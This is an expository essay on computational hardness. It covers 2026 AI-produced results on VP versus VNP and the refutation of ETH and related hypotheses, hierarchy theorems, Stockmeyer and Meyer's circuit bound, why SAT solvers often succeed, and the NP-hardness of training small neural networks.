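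The theorem extends Aaronson's argument from coincidence. For every problem of the type Schaefer classified, and many more, one standard technique called semidefinite programming achieves some approximation ratio, and the theorem implies that doing any better is NP-hard. The theorem doesn't prove P ≠ NP, and no proof of the conjecture could have, because the conjecture would be trivially true if P equalled NP. A reduction could then solve the satisfiability problem it was given and write down a ready-made game with the matching answer. A disproof of the conjecture, however, would have shown that P ≠ NP.

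On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for polynomials. Arithmetic circuits start from variables and constants and can only add and multiply. VP contains the families of polynomials that such circuits can compute with a polynomial number of gates, and VNP is a broader class that includes the permanent.

The determinant of a 2-by-2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices too, the two differ only in the signs of their terms. A 13-by-13 matrix gives more than six billion terms, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out. Elimination, the method taught for solving linear equations, computes the determinant without writing out every term. According to the new theorem, no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent.

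According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that an arithmetic circuit for the permanent of an n-by-n matrix needs at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) gates for some constant c, and OpenAI's proof gives a bound of the same form with 5/4 in place of 4/3. These bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but very slowly. With c set to 1 and natural logarithms, Anthropic's bound for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix is about 520,000 gates, fewer than the matrix's million entries. The best known method takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. The theorem therefore settles whether the permanent is intractable for arithmetic circuits, but it gives almost no information about how long any particular computation must take.

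Anthropic's paper states that it leaves P versus NP open. One reason is that ordinary programs can do things arithmetic circuits can't, such as inspecting a number's digits and branching on them. Another is that the permanent concerns counting. If a table has a row for each worker and a column for each job, with 1 where the worker can do the job and 0 elsewhere, its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Deciding whether there is at least one way is in P. Counting can therefore be much harder than deciding, and a lower bound for counting doesn't carry over to deciding.

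In the other direction, Peter Bürgisser showed in 2000 that if VP equalled VNP for ordinary numbers, a slightly stronger form of P ≠ NP would be false. His proof assumed the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which Anthropic has since proved as well. Because VP and VNP differ, this result, which could have come close to refuting P ≠ NP, does not count against it.

Aaronson had been 97% confident that P ≠ NP, dropped to 95% when ETH fell, and rose to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. The drop took his odds from about 32 to 1 down to 19 to 1. Read literally, this means he considered the fall of ETH about 1.7 times as likely if P = NP as if P ≠ NP. That is a modest update for the loss of a conjecture that so much work depended on. It also fits the ladder of conjectures, because P ≠ NP is the weakest and so is damaged least by the loss of a stronger one. Someone deciding whether to abandon an NP-hard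 goal would hardly act differently at 95% than at 97%.

Aaronson and Fortnow both believe that P ≠ NP but disagree sharply about how soon anyone will prove it. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), posted on 25 November, Aaronson wrote that he now feels "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof is not far off. He changed his mind because of a further OpenAI result from the day before, a proof that multiplying n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. He had never expected any such lower bound above n² to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. He also noted that the VP ≠ VNP proofs seem to avoid the natural-proofs barrier by finishing with diagonalization, which builds something that contradicts every program on a list, as in the halting problem.

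On 3 December, Fortnow responded to the general excitement by saying that he expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He sees no good approach to the problem, and compares using language models on it to cavemen working together to reach the moon. A commenter on Computational Complexity replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, so Fortnow would have to be confident that humans couldn't settle the question in centuries either. That objection to "in my lifetime" seems fair. Fortnow's stronger point is that nobody can name the missing idea, though this was also true of several lower bounds that have since been proved.

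### Hardness that needs no conjecture

Hartmanis and Stearns discovered that algorithms can solve more problems when given more time, a result now called the time hierarchy theorem. For any reasonable time limit f(n), some problem can't be solved in f(n) steps but can be solved in a little more than f(n) × log f(n) steps. The space hierarchy theorem is the counterpart for memory, where any faster-growing limit lets algorithms solve more problems.

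The proof is the halting argument with a time limit added. Let D be a program whose input is the text of another program p followed by padding, n symbols in all. D runs p on that same input for up to 2ⁿ steps. If p finishes with a yes or a no, D gives the opposite answer; if p doesn't finish, D answers no. D always stops, after somewhat more than 2ⁿ steps. Suppose some program q gave the same answers as D in n³ steps. When the input is the text of q with enough padding, 2ⁿ exceeds n³, so D runs q to the end and gives the opposite answer, which means q is wrong on that input. The same argument works for any other polynomial in place of n³.

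EXPTIME is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in at most 2^p(n) steps, where p is a polynomial. D's problem is in EXPTIME but not in P. As with NP, every problem in the class reduces to each of its complete problems in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any EXPTIME-complete problem would therefore give one for D's problem, so no such algorithm exists. One EXPTIME-complete problem is deciding whether a given program stops within k steps, where k is written in digits, so that a limit of 10³⁰ takes only 31 symbols. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that another is deciding who wins from a given position in chess on an n-by-n board with no limit on the number of moves.

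The same reasoning covers NEXP and EXPSPACE, which both contain EXPTIME, so their complete problems lie outside P too. NEXP contains the problems whose yes-answers have exponentially long proofs that a computer can check in time polynomial in the proof's length. One NEXP-complete problem is to decide whether three colours suffice for a graph with 2ⁿ vertices, when the input is a small Boolean circuit that computes which vertices are joined. The colouring would be far too long to write down. EXPSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with exponential memory. Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1972 that deciding whether two text-search patterns match exactly the same strings is EXPSPACE-complete if the patterns may use a shorthand for "this, twice in a row".

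These verdicts don't depend on any item in the table, and no new algorithm can overturn them. Verdicts about PSPACE-complete problems are still conditional, even though these problems look harder than NP-complete ones. Each class in the chain P, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME contains the one before it, and P ≠ EXPTIME, so at least one class must be strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved which. Calling a PSPACE-complete problem intractable therefore requires assuming that P ≠ PSPACE. This is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP, because P ≠ NP implies it.

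## What happened to hardness verdicts when their assumptions were refuted in 2026

Four of the seven conjectures in the table above turned out to be false in October 2026. Theorists had used them to judge that nobody would ever find certain fast algorithms, so the refutations test how reliable such judgements are.

The 3SUM and APSP hypotheses were refuted first. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 5 October 2026) gave an algorithm for 3SUM that takes about n^1.9992 steps instead of n², and one for all-pairs shortest paths that takes about n^2.9995 instead of n³. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

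The savings are tiny. Even if the new 3SUM algorithm had no overheads, it would need only about 1.6% fewer steps than the old one on a billion numbers. The input would have to reach 2^1250 numbers, or about 10^376, before the work was halved. For shortest paths, the network would have to reach 2^2000 points. But any fixed improvement in the exponent was enough to refute the hypotheses.

A hardness verdict can still be true after the conjecture it was derived from is refuted. For example, deciding whether any three of n points lie on a line may still take about n² steps, because a fast algorithm for 3SUM doesn't give a fast algorithm for this problem. But the 3SUM hypothesis is no longer a reason to believe that the problem takes that many steps.

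### Counting solutions without trying them all

On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes ETH, and Anthropic announced another a few hours later. Both companies' models had found their proofs on 16 October, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Both algorithms count the settings that satisfy a formula, and so also determine whether any exist. For n variables and clauses of some fixed length, they take 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps, where the O hides a constant factor. The exponent shrinks as a fraction of n as n grows, so for every δ > 0 the running time is below 2^(δn) once n is large enough.

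To get this bound, both algorithms turn the formula into a tensor network. A simple version has a vertex for each variable, a vertex for each clause, and an edge joining each clause to each variable it mentions. Each edge carries a bit. A clause's vertex has the value 1 if the bits on its edges satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise. A variable's vertex has the value 1 if all its edges carry the same bit and 0 otherwise. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) calls this an equality vertex. Contracting the network means multiplying the values at all the vertices for each way of putting bits on the edges, then adding up the products.

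The three-clause formula from earlier sections gives six vertices and nine edges. Of the 512 ways to put bits on the edges, five give a product of 1 and the rest give 0. The total is therefore 5, the number of satisfying settings.

Adding up 512 products is slower than trying eight settings, but a computer can also contract a network piece by piece, merging two neighbouring vertices by summing over the edges between them. The merged vertex needs a table with one entry for each combination of bits on its remaining edges, so w remaining edges require 2^w entries. This works well when the network has a gap. If 100 variables fall into two sets of 50 and no clause contains variables from both, the computer can count the solutions for each set separately and multiply the counts, which takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*,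 point out that hard formulas typically have no such gap. However one divides the variables, a large share of the clauses contain variables from both sides, so the tables become exponentially large.

Anthropic's algorithm avoids this problem by using many orders of contraction instead of one. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes how it works on a network of K large vertices, with a string of bits on the edge between each pair. The network is hard to split because both ends of an edge must carry the same string. The algorithm rewrites this requirement, for a whole set of edges at once, as an exact sum of simpler terms, some added and some subtracted. Each term can be contracted efficiently in some order, but no single order is efficient for all of them. The algorithm merges groups of vertices term by term, then repeats the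 process on the merged network.

Each level of this recursion squares the number of vertices and multiplies the exponent per bit on the edges by about 1/√2. Starting from 4 vertices, for example, four levels give about 4.3 billion vertices and cut the exponent to a quarter. In general, the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K, which produces the √log n in the running time. The log log n comes from a preliminary step that breaks a general formula into many formulas with few clauses per variable.

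OpenAI's paper also contains a slightly slower algorithm that computes a hard count from easier ones, and Dias and Lima illustrate it with two clauses, (x or y) and (y or z). Five of the eight settings of x, y and z satisfy both. Now replace y in the second clause with the blend (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is a number we can choose. Writing each clause as a polynomial, multiplying the two and summing over all settings gives 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause mentions only z, so the formula splits into two parts that share no variables, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total follows a straight line with slope −2, so at T = 0 it is 3 + 2 = 5. For larger formulas the line becomes a curve of high degree, and the main difficulty is finding enough values of T at which the formula nearly splits.

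### The sizes at which the new algorithms win

A running time with an unknown constant in the exponent can't be used to predict how long any particular formula will take to solve. Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant in OpenAI's general bound were 2, the bound would improve on trying every setting only for formulas with more than about 10^32 variables. If the constant were 10, a formula would need more than 10^3517 variables.

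Several researchers have since calculated the sizes from which the new bound beats older methods. Majdoddin compared it with the best older algorithm, then lowered the crossover sizes by improving Anthropic's recursion. Stefan Szeider made the easier comparison with trying every setting.

| Algorithm | Formulas | Compared with | Size needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, as published | One clause per variable | Best older algorithm | 2^33,858 clauses | Majdoddin |
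| Anthropic's, improved | One clause per variable | Best older algorithm | 2^420 clauses | Majdoddin |
| Anthropic's, improved | Any 3-SAT formula | Best older algorithm | 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables | Majdoddin |
| Anthropic's, as published | Five clauses per variable | Trying every setting | 2^275,616 clauses | Szeider |
| OpenAI's main-text algorithm | Any 3-SAT formula | Trying every setting | At least 2^(1.09 × 10¹⁰) variables | Szeider |

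The smallest number in the table, 2^420, is about 10¹²⁶. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a formula with one clause per atom would be too short by a factor of 10⁴⁶. For general 3-SAT, the number of variables the formula needs has 2.6 billion digits.

The refutations therefore don't affect any formula that anyone could write down. For 3-SAT with 300 variables, the best guarantee is still the older bound of about 1.31ⁿ, or 10³⁵ steps, which would take the example machine from the first section billions of years. A conclusion reached in September 2026 that no known method could guarantee an answer at that size still held in November.

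Better engineering won't make these algorithms useful. To beat the older methods on general 3-SAT, the recursion has to reduce its exponent per edge bit to the order of 1/10,000. Since the exponent falls like 1/√log K, log K has to reach about 10,000², or 100 million, even before counting constants. Majdoddin also proves that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. A usable algorithm would need an exponent that falls much faster as the network grows. No known construction provides one, but someone could still find a different method.

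### Lower bounds with slightly smaller exponents

Theorists had more to lose than practitioners, because many papers conclude that some problem has no subexponential algorithm "unless ETH fails". Within days, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues at MIT, 2026) proposed going back to the older Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). SH rules out exponents such as n^0.99. The new algorithms don't come close to that, because they reduce the exponent from n by a factor of about √log n / log log n, which grows more slowly than any positive power of n.

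Brunner and colleagues first prove that SH, whose original form concerns the length of the formula, is equivalent to a version about 3-SAT and the number of variables. They then give a general rule. Suppose a reduction turns every 3-SAT formula of size s, counting variables plus clauses, into an instance of another problem with size at most about s^b. Under SH, the other problem then has no algorithm that takes 2^(n^(1/b − ε)) steps on instances of size n, for any ε > 0. Here are three of the problems they list, where o(n) means any quantity that becomes a vanishing fraction of n:

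| Problem | Size after the reduction | Ruled out under ETH | Ruled out under SH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Set | Proportional to s | 2^o(n) | 2^O(n^(1−ε)) |
| Planar Hamiltonian Cycle | Proportional to s² | 2^o(√n) | 2^O(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| k × k Clique | Proportional to s / log s | 2^o(k log k) | 2^O(k^(1−ε)) |

The triangle construction from the section on reductions turns a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into an Independent Set instance with 3m vertices. An algorithm that solved n-vertex instances in 2^(n^0.9) steps would therefore solve 3-SAT in 2^((3m)^0.9) steps, or about 2^(2.7m^0.9). For large m this is less than 2^(m^0.95), so no such algorithm exists if SH is true. ETH also ruled out an algorithm for Independent Set that takes 2^(n/log n) steps, but SH does not.

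Planar Hamiltonian Cycle is the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point once in a graph that can be drawn without crossings. The reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a graph with n points, where n is about s², because a drawing of the formula can have about s² crossings and removing each one takes extra points. An algorithm that took 2^(n^0.4) steps would therefore solve 3-SAT in about 2^(s^0.8) steps, again contradicting SH. SH gives lower bounds on the exponent of n^0.49, n^0.499 and so on, as close as one likes to the √n that ETH gave.

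The third row shows a real loss, because ETH ruled out a 2^k-step algorithm for k × k Clique and SH does not. In this problem, the vertices form a square grid, and the task is to pick one from each row so that all the picked vertices are joined to each other. Trying every choice takes k^k steps, which is 10²⁰⁰ for k = 100, while a 2^k-step algorithm would need only about 10³⁰.

Szeider has suggested assuming the old bound for k × k Clique as a new hypothesis, from which several other lost bounds follow. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, more cautiously assumes FPT ≠ W[1]. Under this assumption, no algorithm can find k mutual friends among n people, as in Fortnow's Facebook example, in at most F(k) × n^c steps, where F is a computable function and the exponent c is the same for all k. ETH implied this assumption, which is weaker and still stands. Molter proves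 seven lower bounds from it, and six of them nearly match what ETH used to give.

These repairs restore the verdicts but add no evidence that they are true. SH survived because the new algorithms save so little, and the main reason to believe it is still that nobody has found a faster one. Brunner and colleagues also consider what to assume if SH fails. The next hypothesis would be that satisfiability needs at least 2^(L^β) steps for some fixed β > 0, perhaps a small one. If that were refuted too, one could still conjecture that no algorithm solves satisfiability in quasipolynomial time, and after that only P ≠ NP would remain.

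### A verdict that reversed

At least one prediction based on ETH was wrong. Cluster Editing is the problem of deciding whether adding or deleting at most k edges can turn a graph into separate groups in which every two vertices are joined. Cao and Chen conjectured that some algorithm solves it in 2^o(k) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the graph. Other researchers soon proved that such an algorithm would contradict ETH, and for more than a decade the fastest known algorithm took about 1.62^k steps. After ETH was refuted, Firbas and Sorge (2026) proved the conjecture in *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time*.

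Translating the problem into 3-SAT and running the new algorithms would be slower than using the old method. A solution divides the vertices into any number of groups, and even after the usual simplifications it takes about k log k bits to write down. On a formula with that many variables, the new algorithms would need an exponent of at least about k√log k, which is larger than the old method's exponent.

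Firbas and Sorge therefore simplify the graph first. Their algorithm looks for pairs of joined vertices whose neighbours differ a lot and tries both keeping each pair together and separating it. Either choice uses some of the k allowed changes, and keeping the pair together uses many, so the number of branches stays manageable. Eventually any two joined vertices have nearly the same neighbours. The graph then consists of dense parts, which the algorithm can solve directly, and sparse parts, which it can encode as 3-SAT formulas with a number of clauses proportional to k.

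The old reduction from 3-SAT to Cluster Editing is still correct, so any large speed-up for Cluster Editing would still give one for 3-SAT. Cluster Editing also remains NP-hard. One of the constants in the new algorithm exceeds 2^6000, and Firbas and Sorge say that the algorithm doesn't compete with the older methods at ordinary input sizes.

For many other problems, nobody knows how to use the 3-SAT algorithms. One is Max-k-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) notes that the refutation of ETH gives a subexponential algorithm when the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables, but evidently gives nothing for the general problem. Szeider's k × k Clique is another, because the direct translations into satisfiability need either too many variables or ever longer clauses.

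In *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times*, Gaspers (2026) discusses problems whose solutions must be connected, where again no transfer is known. An example is finding the smallest connected set of vertices that contains a neighbour of every vertex outside it. The best previous methods took about 1.81ⁿ steps, and Gaspers reduces this by other means to 1.6991ⁿ, which is still exponential. For all these problems, the old lower bound has lost its original justification, but no one has yet found an algorithm that disproves it.

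### Whether decades of work became irrelevant

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed ETH, and Ryan Williams of MIT gave AFP their first reactions in an interview published by The Standard. Paturi was surprised, but said that the research built around the hypothesis would not simply disappear. Williams had publicly doubted ETH for years and felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have much preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof and shake his hand. He expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field, but added that improvements usually follow a first breakthrough.

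Williams, one of the leading researchers in the field, openly did not believe ETH, which matters for judging how well advance recognition worked here. Geekweek reports Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 papers used ETH as a premise. Researchers can use a hypothesis as a premise without believing it, so the number of papers doesn't show that experts were sure of ETH.

According to a WIRED headline of 29 October, the breakthrough had made decades of computer science research "irrelevant". NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look. Brunner and colleagues cite the headline but disagree with it, because many of the lower bounds still hold under SH with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.

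I think the headline was mostly wrong.

The reduction is the hard part of most such papers, and it stays correct when the conjecture behind it is refuted. The papers lost the last step, from "as hard as 3-SAT" to a specific running time, and SH usually restores most of that.

More hypotheses were refuted in November. Suppose a list records which trios of people work well together, and the task is to find k people among n such that every trio of them is on the list. Trying every group takes about n^k steps, and the Hyperclique Hypothesis was that no algorithm could lower that exponent by any fixed amount. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) gives an algorithm that lowers it by a fixed percentage. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* reaches a similar result using an ingredient that also appears in OpenAI's refutation of ETH.

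All the verdicts refuted that autumn specified a rate of growth: n² steps, n³ steps, n^k steps, or time exponential in the number of variables. None ruled out only polynomial time. This is partly because weaker claims are harder to refute, and a few months of results can't show that P ≠ NP is safe. But the pattern does suggest how much to trust each kind of verdict. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* treats such hypotheses as marking the current frontier of algorithms, so that anyone who wants a faster algorithm should first try to refute the hypothesis that rules it out. Someone who instead took the 3SUM hypothesis as proof that the search was pointless would have been wrong, although on a billion numbers the faster algorithm would have reduced their running time by at most 1.6%.

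## From a hard class of problems to the single case at hand

Even a hardness result that doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture is about an infinite family of questions, and the person who consults it usually has only one. The step from the family to that one question is the weakest in the argument. If a problem lies outside P, every program that solves it exceeds any given polynomial time limit on infinitely many inputs. The proof need not show which inputs those are, how long the shortest of them is, or whether anyone will ever want to solve one.

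As noted in the first section, for any single yes-or-no question, some one-line program gives the right answer. A longer program can do the same for any finite number of questions. It could, for example, look up the answers in a table covering all formulas of up to a million symbols. Nobody could compile or store such a table, but running time doesn't account for either difficulty. So a lower bound on how running time grows implies nothing, on its own, about inputs below any particular length.

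### Gödel's question about short proofs

Gödel went from a single question to a family of questions in his letter to von Neumann, which is reprinted in English in Computational Complexity's *Kurt Gödel (1906-1978)* (2006). A mathematician wants to settle one statement, but Gödel considered whether a statement F has a proof of at most n symbols, for every F and every n. He defined φ(n) as the number of steps the best possible machine needs for the hardest F, and asked how fast φ(n) grows.

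Gödel could show only that φ(n) grows at least in proportion to n, and he thought it quite possible that φ(n) grows no faster than n or n². Number theory already had shortcuts of this size. For example, to find out whether some square leaves a given remainder on division by a prime p, one can try up to p numbers, or apply a classical theorem and finish in about log p steps. In *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, Urquhart (2010) says that the letter came to light around 1989 and considers it the first formulation of P versus NP. Theorists have since proved that Gödel's problem is NP-complete if n counts towards the length of the input.

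If we fix the statement F and let only n vary, the answer is no for every n below the length of the shortest proof and yes from there on (or always no, if there is no proof). A program can therefore answer the question for every n by comparing n with one built-in number. The problem becomes hard only when F varies too, which is why the result refers to the "worst statement". Its NP-completeness is therefore no reason to think that any particular theorem is out of reach.

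### A lower bound at a stated size

In 1974 Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer found a lower bound that holds even when answers are looked up in a table. They measured the number of gates in a Boolean circuit instead of running time. A circuit has to contain any table it uses, so the size of the table counts. They later published the result in a journal as Stockmeyer and Meyer (2002), *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity*.

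Stockmeyer and Meyer's problem concerns WS1S, a logical language whose sentences are about whole numbers and finite sets of them. One true sentence is "every non-empty finite set has a largest member". An algorithm can decide whether any given sentence is true. But they proved that a Boolean circuit that does so correctly for all sentences of up to 610 symbols must have more than 10¹²⁵ gates. By their estimate, the known universe could hold at most 10¹²⁵ tightly packed protons.

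Stockmeyer and Meyer's proof is a version of the Berry paradox, in which the phrase "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables" names that integer in eighteen. Their counterpart to the phrase is a short sentence about a function that no small Boolean circuit computes.

Writing out all the values of a function that takes 430 bits and returns yes or no takes 2⁴³⁰ bits, which is 1,024 × 2⁴²⁰. Describing a Boolean circuit with 2⁴²⁰ gates takes only about 840 × 2⁴²⁰ bits, because each gate is described by naming its two inputs, at about 420 bits each. There are therefore more functions than circuits of that size, so some function has no such circuit. A 610-symbol sentence can say that the first function without one, in some fixed order, returns yes on a given input. The input takes 133 digits, and the other 477 symbols are always the same. A circuit that decided all such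 sentences could be used to compute the function, so it must be almost as large as the function requires. The exact bound is 2⁴¹⁷ gates, which is more than 10¹²⁵.

Allowing errors hardly helps. A circuit that uses random bits and only has to be right with probability two-thirds on each sentence still needs more than 10¹²⁵ gates for sentences of up to 614 symbols, and no new algorithm can overturn these results.

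This is the strongest form of advance recognition, but the method doesn't carry over to most problems of interest. It works because a few hundred symbols of WS1S can describe astronomically large circuits, and NP-complete problems don't seem to allow such short descriptions. When the paper appeared in 2002, the best lower bounds proved for a problem in NP were at most three gates per input bit. For the paper's input length of 3,660 bits, that is about 11,000 gates.

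The theorem also doesn't show that any particular sentence is hard to decide. If a circuit gets only a few sentences wrong, we can patch it with a table of corrections, which adds about 3,660 gates per sentence. From this, Stockmeyer and Meyer conclude that a circuit with fewer than 10¹²⁴ gates must be wrong on more than 10¹²¹ sentences. There are about 10¹⁰⁹⁷ strings of 610 symbols in their alphabet, and they concede that 10¹²¹ is an insignificant fraction of those that are sentences. They couldn't rule out a small circuit that is right about nearly all of these sentences, so a particular one might well be easy to decide.

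### Why satisfiability solvers often succeed

Many of the satisfiability problems that industry needs to solve turned out to be easy cases. Fichte reports in *Modern SAT Solving* that the largest problems had 215 variables at the first solver competition, in 1991, and have up to 15 to 20 million today. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software.

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver sets variables one at a time and works out what each choice forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it finds the choices responsible and adds a new clause that forbids that combination. Suppose a large formula includes these three clauses:

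(not a or not b or c) and (not a or not c or d) and (not b or not c or not d)

If the solver makes a true and later makes b true, the first clause forces c to be true, the second forces d to be true, and the third then fails. The solver therefore adds the clause (not a or not b). If it had set 20 unrelated variables between a and b, a plain search could repeat this failure for each of their 2²⁰ settings, about a million in all. With the new clause, the solver sets b to false as soon as a is true.

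This only helps if a few short clauses can rule out most of the search, and researchers still disagree about which formulas have this property. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, measured how solving time grows for 766 families of formulas from hardware checking. Each formula describes a design running for K steps and is satisfiable if something can go wrong. They ran K from 1 to 100 and fitted a curve to each family's solving times:

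| Growth of solving time with K | Families |
|---|---|
| Linear | 333 |
| Polynomial, but faster than linear | 268 |
| Exponential | 148 |
| Unclassified | 17 |

About a fifth of the families showed the exponential growth one might fear from worst-case theory. Zhang and colleagues had switched off some of the solver's usual simplifications, so a full solver might do better. No obvious feature of the formulas, such as the number of clauses per variable or the tendency of variables to form clusters, separates the fast families from the slow ones.

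In *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) propose an explanation. Suppose we can cut an unsatisfiable formula into consecutive chunks so that, after each chunk, a short list of clauses summarizes everything so far that matters for the rest of the formula. In hardware checking, the summary after step 10 might be that a certain counter never exceeds 9. The solver can then work through the chunks in order without going back. Singh and colleagues call the sequence of summaries a proofdoor, and prove that if the summaries are small and each chunk is simple enough, an idealized solver can find a polynomial-size proof in polynomial time.

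Zhang and colleagues found small proofdoors in the linear families, but the proofdoors they sampled in the exponential families grew exponentially. When they scrambled some of the easy formulas, the proofdoors became larger and the solver slowed down, although the logical question was the same.

A proofdoor is hard to recognize in advance. Singh and colleagues prove that deciding whether a formula has a proofdoor of a given size is NP-hard, even when the chunks are given. They also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every family of formulas, whether its members have proofs of polynomial size. An engineer who wants to know whether a solver can handle 100 steps will probably learn more from timing it on 10, 20 and 30 steps than from any theorem.

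### Where the solvers fail

In some cases, theory does predict that a solver will fail. Each learned clause follows from earlier ones by a rule called resolution, which combines two clauses when one contains a variable and the other contains its negation. In the example, combining the second and third clauses eliminates d and gives (not a or not b or not c), and combining that with the first clause gives (not a or not b). When a solver finds that a formula is unsatisfiable, its run therefore amounts to a resolution proof, and it must take at least as many steps as the shortest such proof.

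Some simple facts have only enormous resolution proofs. One is the pigeonhole principle, by which 21 pigeons can't fit into 20 holes with one pigeon to a hole. Writing this case down takes 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Buss (2018), in *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness*, cites Haken's 1985 theorem that resolution proofs of this principle grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. The theorem doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, but it applies only to resolution, and a program that can count can settle the question immediately.

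Buss's other example is a satisfiable formula whose solution is probably hard to find. It describes the multiplication of two unknown numbers and requires the product to be a given 600-digit number, so any satisfying setting reveals the factors. Researchers expect such formulas to be hard for every method, not just resolution, but that is a conjecture about typical instances, which the next section discusses.

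### Training a three-node network

Blum and Rivest showed in the late 1980s, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, that training is hard even for very small neural networks. Their network has n inputs that are each 0 or 1, two hidden nodes that receive all the inputs, and one output node that receives the outputs of the two hidden nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs +1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. The problem is to decide, given a list of examples labelled positive or negative, whether some choice of weights and thresholds makes the network label every example correctly.

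They reduce from a problem called Set Splitting: given a collection of sets, can we divide the elements into two groups so that neither group contains a whole set? Take the elements 1, 2 and 3 and the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Each element becomes a negative example (100, 010 and 001), each set becomes a positive one (110 and 011), and 000 is also positive. A hidden node acts as a plane that cuts some points off from 000. If one plane cut off both 100 and 010, it would also cut off 110, which is positive. So the elements that each plane cuts off can't include a whole set, and two planes that together cut off all the negative examples give a valid split. Here one plane can take elements 1 and 3 and the other element 2. (Six further examples rule out other ways for the output node to combine the planes.)

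Blum and Rivest added that training algorithms such as back-propagation, which process the examples one at a time, were therefore likely to run slowly. Today developers use back-propagation to train networks with billions of weights. The theorem is still true, so one of its premises must not hold in practice.

Stephen Judd had already shown that, for networks in general, the problem stays NP-complete even if the network has to get only two-thirds of the examples right. Switching to smoother nodes doesn't avoid the difficulty either, because Judd's result covers many kinds of node. The premises that matter are that the network is fixed in advance and that the examples may be the worst possible.

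Blum and Rivest noted the first of these ways around the problem. Training one variant of their network is NP-complete, but a single node can fit the same examples if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. For 1,000 inputs, this adds about 500,000 more, and a standard method then finds the weights in polynomial time. Developers of large networks can likewise add nodes and change the design until gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, works well enough. Their examples are also photographs and text rather than the output of a reduction from Set Splitting.

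Meanwhile, the theoretical results on training neural networks have become more discouraging. *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* (Abrahamsen et al.) shows that finding weights that bring the total error below a given threshold is as hard as solving systems of polynomial equations and inequalities in real numbers. If that is harder than any problem in NP, as most experts expect, good weights can exist without a short proof that they do. The result has not changed how people train networks in practice.

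### Making the verdict fit the case

Theorists have three standard ways to bring a hardness result closer to the instances people care about.

Someone with a particular case to solve can look for a feature of the input that explains the difficulty. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in at most F(k) × n^c steps, where k measures the feature and the exponent c is the same for all k. Vertex Cover is an example, with k as the size of the cover. The algorithm picks any edge. One of the edge's two ends must be in the cover, so the algorithm tries both, and in each case goes on to an edge that the chosen vertices don't touch. The search stops after k choices, so it has at most 2^k branches. For a cover of 20 vertices in a graph of 10,000, this is about a million branches, whereas there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ sets of 20 vertices. The method is useless if the smallest cover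 has 5,000 vertices.

Another way is to ask for less than the best answer. An approximation algorithm guarantees a result within a stated factor of the optimum, and theorists can often prove that guaranteeing a better factor is NP-hard. For Vertex Cover, the simple method described earlier guarantees a factor of 2, and the Unique Games Conjecture implies that guaranteeing any smaller constant is NP-hard. Such a guarantee may not carry over to a closely related problem. If the smallest cover of a 1,000-vertex graph has 500 vertices, the method may return all 1,000. The vertices outside a cover form an independent set, so the largest independent set has 500 vertices, but the one left by the method's cover is empty. For Independent Set, David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that even guaranteeing a factor of n^0.99 on graphs with n vertices is NP-hard.

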